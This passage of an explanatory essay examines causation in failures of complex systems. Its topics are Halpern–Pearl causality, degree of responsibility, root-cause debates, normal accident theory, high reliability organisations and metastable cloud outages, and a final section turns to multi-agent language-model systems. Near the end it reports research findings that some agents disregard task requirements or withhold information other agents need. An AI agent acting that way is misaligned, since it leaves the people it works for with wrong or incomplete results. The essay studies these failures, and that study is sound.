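2. There is some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, in which the outcome depends on the action. The action must still produce the outcome in that contingency, even if the analyst puts intermediate steps back to their actual values.
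3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

With two routing agents, the contingency is that one stays idle. The other then determines whether the load is 2,800 or 3,100, so it is a cause.

The condition about intermediate steps keeps backups that never came into play from counting as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway, but it meets the Halpern–Pearl definition in the contingency that Billy does not throw. Billy's throw does not meet the definition. His rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it never actually did, and if we hold that fact fixed in the contingency without Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. A standby copy of the cost agent, ready to remove an instance if the first copy did not, would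 fail the definition for the same reason.

This verdict depends on how the analyst builds the model. Chockler and Halpern show that Billy is also a cause in a simpler model, which has variables for the two throws and the broken bottle but not for whose rock hit. They note that the equations are typically obvious once an analyst has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables may not be.

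Chockler and Halpern then replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Chockler and Halpern note that people describe the cause in such a case as somewhat "diffuse".

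| Agent | One routing agent, 800 requests per second | Two routing agents, 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Performance agent | 1 | 1 |
| Cost agent | 1 | 1 |
| Each routing agent | 1 | 1/2 |

In the original example, k is 0 for all three agents, so each scores 1. With two routing agents, one has to be idle before the other affects the outcome, so k is 1 and each of the two scores 1/2.

These numbers are not shares of the failure, since they add up to 3 in the original example. They also depend on how investigators divide the system into components. Suppose ten routing agents sent 80 requests per second each instead of one agent sending 800. The load would still be 3,600, but idling any single agent would not prevent the overload. Three agents are enough to push the load past 3,000, so seven would have to be idle before idling one more prevented the overload, which gives each agent a score of 1/8.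 The database receives the same traffic, but from ten agents with low scores instead of one with the maximum score. The score does not measure fault either, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had.

Researchers are still revising the definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows the analyst to hold other variables only at their actual values. Under that rule, neither of the two routing agents is a cause alone, because the other did send its traffic, but together they are one joint cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) sets out twelve formal definitions, including one equivalent to Halpern's, and recommends one. Most of this disagreement concerns duplicated and backup causes. The tests described here agree on the original three-agent example, which has neither.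 *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the common idea as a conditional but-for test, in which the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given some suitable further condition.

### Where the analysis stops

All these tests start from a list of candidate causes, and somebody has to decide how far back the list goes. In 2000 a Singapore Airlines crew at Taipei tried to take off from a closed runway. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) points out that a critical taxiway light had burnt out and that the explanation could end there. It could also continue to Taiwan's position outside the United Nations, which meant that international rules on lights and their maintenance did not formally apply to the airport, and then to the Chinese civil war. The stopping point can depend on a person's job, so a diplomat might continue past the light where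 an airport manager would stop.

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observes that the causes investigators identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis, which he called a stop rule. In the three-agent example, people could all be right about the facts and still stop at different points. An engineer on the routing team might stop at the routing agent's limit because the team can change it. The owner of the shared list would have reason to go a step further, and a finance manager might ask why the company runs only four instances at 70% use.

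Mackie describes a related choice, which he calls the causal field. Someone who asks what causes influenza may want to know why some people catch it and others do not, and then the virus is a good answer. If they want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, the virus is part of the background and the explanation must be something else. Similarly, someone who asks why the database failed may want to know why it failed that night, and the answer is that the load reached 70%. If they want to know why this tier failed when others at 70% did not, the load does not explain the difference.

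Investigators often take these choices from their manuals. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight such manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight were based on what they call a complex linear model of accidents, and the causes that investigators found reflected that model. Those causes then typically became specific problems to fix, so the model also influenced the repairs. Reiman and Rollenhagen note that people can keep a bad model even after an accident, because they can explain the accident in terms they already accept.

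*A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) reports that everyday work pressures affect even advanced methods of investigation. Investigators may therefore stop tracing causes more because of a practical limit, such as a deadline, than because of any theory of accidents.

Investigators choose which questions to ask, but their findings aren't arbitrary. Everyone who accepts the same model of the system will reach the same answer to a question like "Would the database have failed if the cost agent had done nothing?"

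### The case against root causes

Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety, wrote the best-known attack on root causes, a short treatise called *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argues that hospitals, power plants and transport systems have so many defences that one failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Several small failures have to combine, each necessary but not sufficient on its own, so isolating one as the root cause is "fundamentally wrong". He thinks people do it because they have a social and cultural need to blame something specific.

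The psychologist James Reason had used almost the same wording eight years earlier in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), which attributes several disasters to many causal factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) later applied Cook's version to software outages. It adds that engineers who are uncomfortable talking about mistakes may want to finish the investigation quickly, which encourages them to oversimplify.

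Cook argues from several faults, but the three-agent example has none. His conclusion still holds there because it requires only that the actions be jointly sufficient, not that any of them be a failure. The word "necessary" is harder to apply, because in the version with two routing agents, neither agent's traffic is necessary for the overload. Calling each action "a necessary part of a sufficient set" would cover both versions. Cook's claim that catastrophe takes several failures is an observation about well-defended systems and need not hold for those with few defences.

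After an accident, organisations tend to block the last action in the chain. Cook argues that this does little to prevent future accidents, because the mixture of hidden flaws keeps changing and the same accident was unlikely to happen again anyway. New safeguards also add complexity and create new ways to fail.

Dekker and colleagues cite an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006, which found that 96% of the reports blamed the flight crew in large part and 81% blamed people alone. They attribute this to what they call a Newtonian assumption, that when a system fails, one of its parts must have broken. They argue that in a complex system, each component responds to local information and none contains a representation of the whole system, so an accident can result from components working normally.

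So far this fits the three-agent example well. But Dekker and colleagues also argue that selecting causes is always "an act of construction", that nobody can fully reconstruct the conditions behind an accident, and that investigators might gather several accounts from different perspectives instead of looking for causes. In one of their cases, American fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. Scott Snook, who studied the case, looked for somebody to blame and ended up asking what was left if no one had done anything wrong. Dekker and colleagues say he realised that "bad effects can happen with no causes".

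Snook's question does not support that description. Its premise is that nobody did anything wrong, but an action can cause harm without being wrong, as all three agents' actions did. The point about selection is sound, and Dekker and colleagues add that it does not make all accounts equally good. Their doubts about reconstruction apply better to a large organisation, with its unwritten routines and half-remembered conversations, than to software that records what it does. The three-agent example also shows that a failure need not be very complex to have no single cause, since three short rules were enough to produce one.

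*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that there had been two lenses in the room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon individually responsible for choosing the lens, and it added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

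The hospital had named two causes, so its mistakes went beyond fixating on one. It also relied on reminders and instructions instead of changing how lenses reached the operating room. Peerally and colleagues find this pattern across health care and give several reasons for it. Local staff usually investigate, rather than trained accident investigators, and they have 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the US. They may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out problems the organisation cannot or does not want to address. Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions.

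"The Problem with Root Cause Analysis" first criticizes the method's name for implying that there is one root cause to find. It still calls the method promising, and recommends professional investigators, analysis across many incidents and better-designed remedies.

### The case for keeping them

Defenders of root-cause analysis can accept much of this. The consultancy Patient Safety Solutions replied to the same criticisms in *Trolling the RCA* (2017), insisting that the method "is not dead". A hospital can run a poor investigation with any method, and an investigation that names five contributing factors may still produce no corrective action beyond a poster.

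Refusing to name a root cause also carries a risk. Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, objects to the message that accidents emerge unpredictably from complex systems and that organisations must simply accept them. Naming a root cause at least commits somebody to a repair. When AWS called the race condition the root cause of its 2025 outage, engineers had a specific defect to remove, whether or not the label was right.

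A defender can also look for the root cause outside the individual actions. Tang and colleagues place the root cause of a cross-system failure in the interaction between the systems. In the three-agent example, the equivalent would be a missing coordination rule that an instance's capacity counts only once the instance can serve requests. If the cost and routing agents had followed this rule, the cost agent would have found use at 70% and done nothing. The routing agent would have sent its 800 requests per second to four working instances, and nobody would have noticed anything. The missing rule comes close to the traditional definition of a root cause, because adding it prevents the failure and keeps it from returning in the same form.

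Other single changes would also have worked:

- The cost agent could wait five minutes after any order before it removes an instance.
- The cost agent could remove the newest instance instead of the oldest.
- The routing agent alone could base its limit on serving instances.
- The company could keep spare instances running so that new capacity is available at once.

Any of these repairs would have prevented the overload, so the success of one does not show that it addressed the one true cause. The repairs differ in how much else they prevent. A limit on the routing agent would not stop the cost agent from removing a working instance on another night, when the load might rise for a different reason. The coordination rule corrects both agents. Bronson and colleagues reason similarly when they call the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, the root cause of persistent outages. On this view,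 calling something a root cause is a recommendation about where to make the repair.

Even the best repair may have side effects. If the performance agent also stopped counting instances that were starting up, it would keep measuring use at 70% or more and might order new instances at every check until the first ones were ready. Flink had a similar problem when it kept requesting containers from YARN that it had already requested. The performance agent needs to count the instances it has ordered, while the other two need to count those that are working. The diagnosis that "the agents lacked a coordination rule" is therefore less complete than it appears, because the agents need different rules.

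### What the argument establishes

People who argue about root causes often confuse three claims: that a failure had no cause, that it had no unique cause, and that no component was the cause.

The failure in the three-agent example does have causes. If one agent's action is changed and the load is recalculated, the failure disappears. In a real incident, the evidence may be too poor for investigators to identify the causes, as with some of the Spanish power plants, even though the causes exist.

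The claim that no unique cause exists is correct, and the but-for test and NESS both support it, but it is also true of almost every failure, including ordinary ones. The steel bracket with the badly drilled hole needed a load to break it, and an inspector could have found the crack in time. A single change can still be enough to prevent a failure that has no unique cause. The panel on the Iberian blackout could consistently find that there was no single root cause and that larger reserves of reactive power would have prevented the cascade, because larger reserves were one of several changes that could have done so.

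The claim that no component was the cause applies to the three-agent example but not to the bracket. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that people's judgments about causes depend partly on what is normal. Brackets normally carry loads and do not normally have badly drilled holes, so the hole stands out. When every action is locally correct, no component has departed from its specification, so people cannot single out a cause this way. The agents' actions still caused the failure, and somebody may have designed the system badly, but there is no faulty component that would explain the rest.

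One fault can still dominate, however. Suppose instead that a bug makes the cost agent remove three of the four serving instances at minute 1. The remaining instance can serve 1,000 requests per second but receives 2,800. The database now fails whatever the performance and routing agents do, so only the cost agent's action passes the but-for test. That action also breaks the agent's own rule, which allows one removal in ten minutes. Calling the bug the root cause would be reasonable, even though the failure also required customer traffic.

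A fault can be the main cause of one part of an incident and not another. Without the race condition, Amazon's database service and everything that depended on it would have stayed up that night, so the race condition is a but-for cause of the entire outage. But any database interruption long enough for the leases to expire could have caused the backlog of expired leases that kept customers from starting new servers for hours after the repair. Fixing the race condition therefore prevents only one of the ways such a backlog could form.

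## What makes such failures likely, and can they be avoided?

In 1979 the organisational theorist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He followed it with an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some kinds of system will have accidents like this one however well people design and run them.

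### Normal accidents

The theory has two variables. Interactive complexity means that components can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan for and the operators cannot readily see, whereas in a linear system each step affects the next in a familiar order. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack or delay between components that a disturbance in one quickly reaches the next. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short review on a US government patient safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started.

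Perrow arranged systems on a chart with these two variables as its axes. The table gives one example from each corner.

| | Mostly linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loosely coupled | Post office | University |

When part of a dam fails, nobody can isolate it and other parts fail too, but engineers can foresee how the failure will spread. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but they have plenty of slack. Perrow points out that somebody can stand in for an absent teacher or dean, and that there is time to delay or retract a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions and little time to respond to them.

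By Perrow's count, four things went wrong at Three Mile Island in about 13 seconds. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. The fourth fault was a control-room light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Part of the core melted because cooling water escaped for more than two hours and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They cut it back because their instruments indicated that the system was too full, and they had been trained not to overfill it.

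Perrow thought such accidents inevitable because nobody can foresee every combination of small faults, and a tightly coupled system leaves no time to work out what is happening. He also warned, as Cook later did, that new safeguards add complexity. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow argued that operators of a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but that tight coupling calls for central control and strict obedience to procedure. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

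Perrow considered the improvements to training, equipment and design after Three Mile Island useful but minor. He suggested that if a complex and tightly coupled system could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps it should not exist.

Accidents can be "normal" or "inevitable" in this sense and still be rare. Perrow compared them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. A system with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year has about a 63% chance of having one within a century, but most of the people who run it will never see one.

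The accidents he defines begin with several small component failures. The three-agent example has none, so it falls outside his definition, but his two variables still describe it well. The cost agent reacts to the performance agent's order through a shared list, an interaction that nobody planned. The agents act one minute apart, while new capacity takes five minutes to arrive. If they acted ten minutes apart, all eight instances would be serving before the cost agent removed one, and no requests would go unserved. The example also shows that a small system can be interactively complex.

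### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations with dangerous technology had so few accidents. Its members, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high reliability organisations.

On an aircraft carrier, a young crew with high turnover launches and lands planes at short intervals on a moving deck, surrounded by fuel and weapons. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how this works. Several people watch each critical step, and even the most junior person on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger. The formal hierarchy governs routine work, but when the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever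 knows the job best.

This is a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew is centralised at some times and decentralised at others. The psychologist Karl Weick offered another in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987). If training and shared stories give people the same assumptions, they can act consistently without waiting for orders.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not tell how many others had the same habits and had accidents anyway. It's also unclear how well its cases test Perrow's theory. Perrow thought better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so he would have expected its good record.

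Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected this history to favour the high reliability school, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had discipline, money and backup systems. But he found many close calls in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

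Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. The alarm was a safeguard, but it created a danger of its own. He also found that military organisations had often hidden or explained away their close calls, which limited what they could learn from them. La Porte objected, in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records but never claimed that these organisations could rule out accidents.

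The same incident can support either side. Some readers will focus on how a bear nearly caused nuclear-armed aircraft to launch, and others on how people stopped the launch in time. The absence of a catastrophe does little to settle the debate, because a system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 years without one.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected to the theory itself in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so analysts can disagree about where a system belongs on the chart, and they may be tempted to call it complex because it has had an accident. Hopkins also argued that the theory applies to very few accidents. Perrow had conceded much of this, since he did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents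 and attributed them to more ordinary failures by the people in charge.

Hopkins later questioned even Perrow's main case, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The accident was foreseeable, because engineers at the company that designed both reactors had written memos warning that this could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

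Perrow's theory better explains why ordinary faults sometimes grow into disasters and why another alarm may not help, while the high reliability research better explains why organisations with similar technology have different records. (Leveson rejects parts of both and treats safety as a problem of control.) Neither would help an engineer much with the three-agent example. Even watchful staff could hardly have intervened in two minutes, and "complex and tightly coupled" describes the danger without showing which rule to change. To find that rule, the engineer would need to examine how the actions combine.

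### How correct actions combine badly

One common mechanism is a decision based on information that is no longer true. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act appropriately for the world as their model represents it when the actual world is different. The slow Enactor in Amazon's outage did this when it relied on an old check. Information can also be recorded before it is true, as in the list of instances in the three-agent example.

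Components may also interpret the same signal differently. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that began when a data centre's air conditioning failed. A server overheated, and a temperature-management program put it to sleep to cool. The load balancer treated the server's inactivity as spare capacity and sent it more work. The server overheated again, and the cycle repeated.

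In other cases, components keep undoing each other's work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe an outage at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular message, or heartbeat. When a server stopped sending heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it. This is reasonable if the server has crashed, but a very busy server may also fail to send heartbeats.

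The outage began when some servers crashed:

1. The remaining servers took over the work and became too busy to send heartbeats.
2. The manager put them to sleep and ordered replacements.
3. Going to sleep was almost immediate, but waking up took longer. In the meantime, even fewer servers carried the load, and they missed heartbeats too.
4. The replacements finally woke up, found themselves doing the work of all the sleeping servers, and became overloaded in turn.

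The number of active servers kept rising and falling after the crashed machines had recovered. The three-agent example has the same imbalance between removing and adding capacity.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues' solution is to keep a silent server working until its replacement is ready. The wait has to be longer than the time a server needs to wake up plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If those were 60 seconds and 10 seconds, the manager would have to wait more than 70 seconds, because another replacement, ordered up to 10 seconds later, might still be waking up after 60. The researchers proved that the redesigned manager always recovers if every crashed server eventually comes back and servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. The second condition is a simplification, since a real server may need time to clear its backlog.

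#### Interference in the cockpit

Airliners also have many automated systems acting on the same machine. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzes eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to examine how these systems behaved. It traces how the roles of people and machines came to be mismatched with the actual situation, and how those mismatches were resolved.

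Woods describes findings that automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover, and can interfere with one another. One system can also hide a problem in another by compensating for it, and the aircraft may then drift into an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. For example, an autopilot might hold the wings level against a growing imbalance until it reaches the limit of its control and returns control to the crew when the aircraft is about to roll. Each correction is right at the time, but together the corrections remove the signs that would have warned the pilots.

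The researchers also found that backups can fail when systems designed to be independent share a hidden dependency, so that one fault disables both. False alarms led some crews to take the wrong action, and floods of alarms hid the cues they needed. Crews were still central to resolving these problems, often by changing which automated systems were active. This supports the high reliability school's view of skilled operators, though crews need time and must be able to see what the automation is doing, a condition Perrow would recognise.

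The analysis covered eighteen incidents and accidents but no uneventful flights, so it can show that such interference happens but not how often. Many of the cases also involved bad sensor data or faulty logic, which makes them more like Perrow's accidents than like the three-agent example.

### Overload that sustains itself

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an outage that outlasts its trigger because the system's own behaviour sustains it.

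Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. A program that gets no answer within one second gives up and tries again, at most twice. The server queues up to 5,000 requests, handles the oldest first, and drops new ones without replying when the queue is full.

Now suppose the server freezes for ten seconds. Nobody gets an answer, so every request is sent three times. By the third second the server is receiving 2,400 requests per second, and in the fourth its queue fills up. After the ten seconds, it starts working again at full speed.

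| | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total | Completed per second | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Later in the freeze | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| After the freeze | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 0 |

A request that joins the full queue waits five seconds, and by then the program that sent it has given up. The server is therefore using all its capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for. No customer gets an answer in time, even though nothing is broken any more, so every new request still produces two retries and demand stays at 2,400.

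Waiting will not help, because demand is three times the number of new requests and drops below the 1,000 per second the server can handle only if new requests fall below about 333 per second. If engineers cut new requests to 300 per second, the server receives 900 and the queue shrinks by 100 per second. After 40 seconds the queue is down to 1,000 requests, answers begin to arrive within a second, and the retries stop. Engineers could instead turn off retries and leave new requests at 800 per second. The queue would then shrink by 200 per second and reach 1,000 requests in 20 seconds.

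In Bronson and colleagues' terms, the server is stable below 333 new requests per second and vulnerable between 333 and 1,000. A vulnerable system works normally until something disturbs it, and Huang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the disturbance's size and duration. If the server froze for half a second, the queue would reach only 400 requests, nobody would wait longer than a second, and the backlog would clear.

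An operator could avoid the danger by keeping the load below 333, but that would leave two thirds of the server's capacity idle. Companies run their systems in the vulnerable range because it is much cheaper. Charapko (2024) adds in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that they sometimes cannot avoid that range.

#### Why the trigger is a poor thing to repair

By the time engineers investigate, repairing the trigger may do nothing to end the outage. In the example, the freeze is already over and the server is healthy. Finding out why it froze might prevent another freeze, but a burst of customers or a slow network could also fill the queue. Limiting retries protects the server from any trigger that relies on them. If programs could retry only one request in ten, demand after the freeze would be at most 880, and the queue would clear. Bronson and colleagues also list caching, slow error handling and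 load balancing among the sources of trouble, and Brooker thinks there are many more.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though a few are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as bad configuration changes. About 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. Engineers shed load in over 55% of the cases. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

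At least four of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade were metastable failures, and the recovery backlog in Amazon's 2025 outage behaved similarly. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare cause of failures overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. As with Tang and colleagues' count, the pattern may not hold for smaller outages.

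Triggers are still worth repairing, especially when they are bugs. Shedding load during an outage is also sensible, but it turns customers away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the deeper problem in a retry storm is the order in which the server handles requests. If it kept new requests in a separate queue and served those first, the 800 per second in the example would fit within its capacity of 1,000. That queue would drain, answers would arrive in time, and the programs would stop retrying.

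### Finding the problem before it happens

Such failures are hard to test for because they require a particular combination of settings, load and bad luck. Engineers at AWS and their academic colleagues have tried to narrow the search with mathematical models. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received five. Programs waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After five minutes, the researchers tripled the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returned it to normal.

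With a queue that could hold 150 requests, the server still had not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later, but it did recover with a queue limited to 35. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as programs will wait, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. An engineer might well have chosen the longer queue as safer, since it turns fewer requests away.

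The mathematical model gives an answer in seconds, and the simulation checks it in minutes. A test service on real infrastructure takes hours, and in one comparison its share of retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues say that these results have little practical value until engineers confirm them on the actual system. They simulated at most three interdependent services, far fewer than a large cloud company runs.

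*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that looks for loops in the software itself. It gives the example of an Amazon outage in July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a bug caused a program to move many small pieces of data to a few servers. Those servers had to list every piece in their status reports, so the reports were long and arrived late. The program then marked the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to others, which sent long reports of their own.

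No single test is likely to reproduce all of this, so CSnake looks for one link at a time. It runs one of the software's existing tests normally, then runs it again after introducing a delay, an error or a false status. If another fault appears only in the second run, CSnake records that the introduced fault caused it. This procedure applies the but-for test by experiment. CSnake then joins links from different tests and searches for chains that lead back to their starting point.

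In HBase, a distributed database, it built such a loop from three tests:

1. In one test, a delay in assigning data to servers caused errors on those servers.
2. In another, the same kind of error left the load balancer with too few usable servers, because it needed at least three.
3. In the third, a failed load balancer caused the software to repeat the assignments, adding to the load that could cause the original delay.

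Joining links can produce a contradictory chain, because one link might occur only under conditions that rule out the next. CSnake checks that links are compatible by comparing the software's behaviour around the fault they share, but the check is approximate. The researchers found no contradictory chains among the loops it reported.

CSnake found 15 previously unknown self-sustaining failures in five systems, two of which were versions of the same file system. Developers had confirmed five and fixed two by publication. Introducing a single fault and watching whether it came back would have missed 11 of the 15. The tool also raises many false alarms. Its widest search produced 121 groups of suspected loops, of which 17 were genuine, including two duplicates. Allowing only one delay per loop produced 54 groups, of which 16 were genuine. Many of the false alarms were real slowdowns that developers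 already knew about and accepted.

CSnake would probably miss the three-agent example. It injects a fault and searches for chains of events that lead back to the same fault. The three agents report no errors, and their actions lead to the overload without forming a loop. Many of the problems CSnake found also involved poor error handling, such as HBase's endless retries, which developers can fix in one program.

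Farahbakhsh and colleagues offer a more general check. They give each component a measure of how far it is from where it should be. For a server, this could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one step. The measure is zero when all is well, and the component's own actions never increase it. The researchers proved that if the components can settle down together under good conditions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can increase the next one's measure or keep it from falling. An engineer can therefore examine the components in pairs and see whether the harmful effects form a cycle. A cycle does not make failure certain, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act.

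The proof covers only the interactions that the engineer included in the model. In the air conditioning failure, the load balancer and the temperature-control program affected each other through heat, which software designers rarely model.

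## Do systems of AI agents fail in this way?

The three agents in the example could be ordinary scripts, because each follows a fixed rule. An agent built on a language model usually gets a goal in plain English, such as "cut spending on idle servers", and has to work out what to do. Such agents can still fail in the same way, but it is harder to tell whether each one acted correctly.

### What language models change

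Suppose a language model replaces the cost agent's rule. At minute 1 it finds eight instances on the list and a load of 2,800 requests per second. In one run it might remove the oldest instance, as the script did. In another it might check whether the four instances that are only a minute old are serving yet, and wait. Engineers could reproduce the script's failure because a script makes the same choice every time, but the model might pass many tests and still remove the wrong instance one night. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, note that small changes in the wording of an instruction can change what a language model does.

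Agents also pass work to each other in ordinary language, which makes it easy to leave out details. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty airport field would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

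An agent often cannot tell whether another agent's action was a decision or a mistake. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a test in which two agents had to agree on a route across a street map, but only one of them could see the walls. That agent swapped the rows and columns when it gave the positions of six walls. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but accepted the wall positions, and the agreed route relied on them. The partner had little reason to object because everything it knew about the walls came from the other agent.

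Using a second agent to check the first helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

An AI agent can also act on outdated information because reasoning takes time. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping simultaneous actions from interfering, describes an agent that reads a plan and then acts on the old version after another agent has corrected it. Amazon's Enactor made a similar error during unusual delays, but a language model needs time to choose its next step even when nothing is delayed.

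### Studies of failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure from more than 200 traces of seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Many later studies start from their classification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each of Cemri and colleagues' three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
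|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent disregards a requirement of the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information that another needs |
| Verification | 21% | No agent checks the result properly |

The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had refined the definitions together beforehand, so the score shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones. Reid and colleagues, who cite a later version of the paper, attribute roughly one in three failures to poor coordination.

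That share does not measure how many failures happened without a faulty agent. An agent that withholds information or fails to ask an obvious question has done something wrong, even if the damage appears only when another agent acts. The classification has no category for failures in which correct actions combine badly, so it could not have counted them. The traces also come from models that are now well out of date.

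Later researchers have found that one label is sometimes not enough to describe a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the categories to three failures by groups of forecasting agents. Two fitted, but the third, in which the agents settled on a middle estimate, did not fit any single category cleanly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes may interact.

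Research on software bugs, by contrast, has found causes that look like ordinary defects. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sampled 385 faults from 40 software projects for building or running agents. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project depended on (21.9%). But the researchers drew the faults from resolved bug reports and merged code changes, where one would expect to find defects. Some of the format mismatches may also resemble the one between Spark and HDFS, where neither program was wrong by its own specification.

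#### Agents that work for different parties

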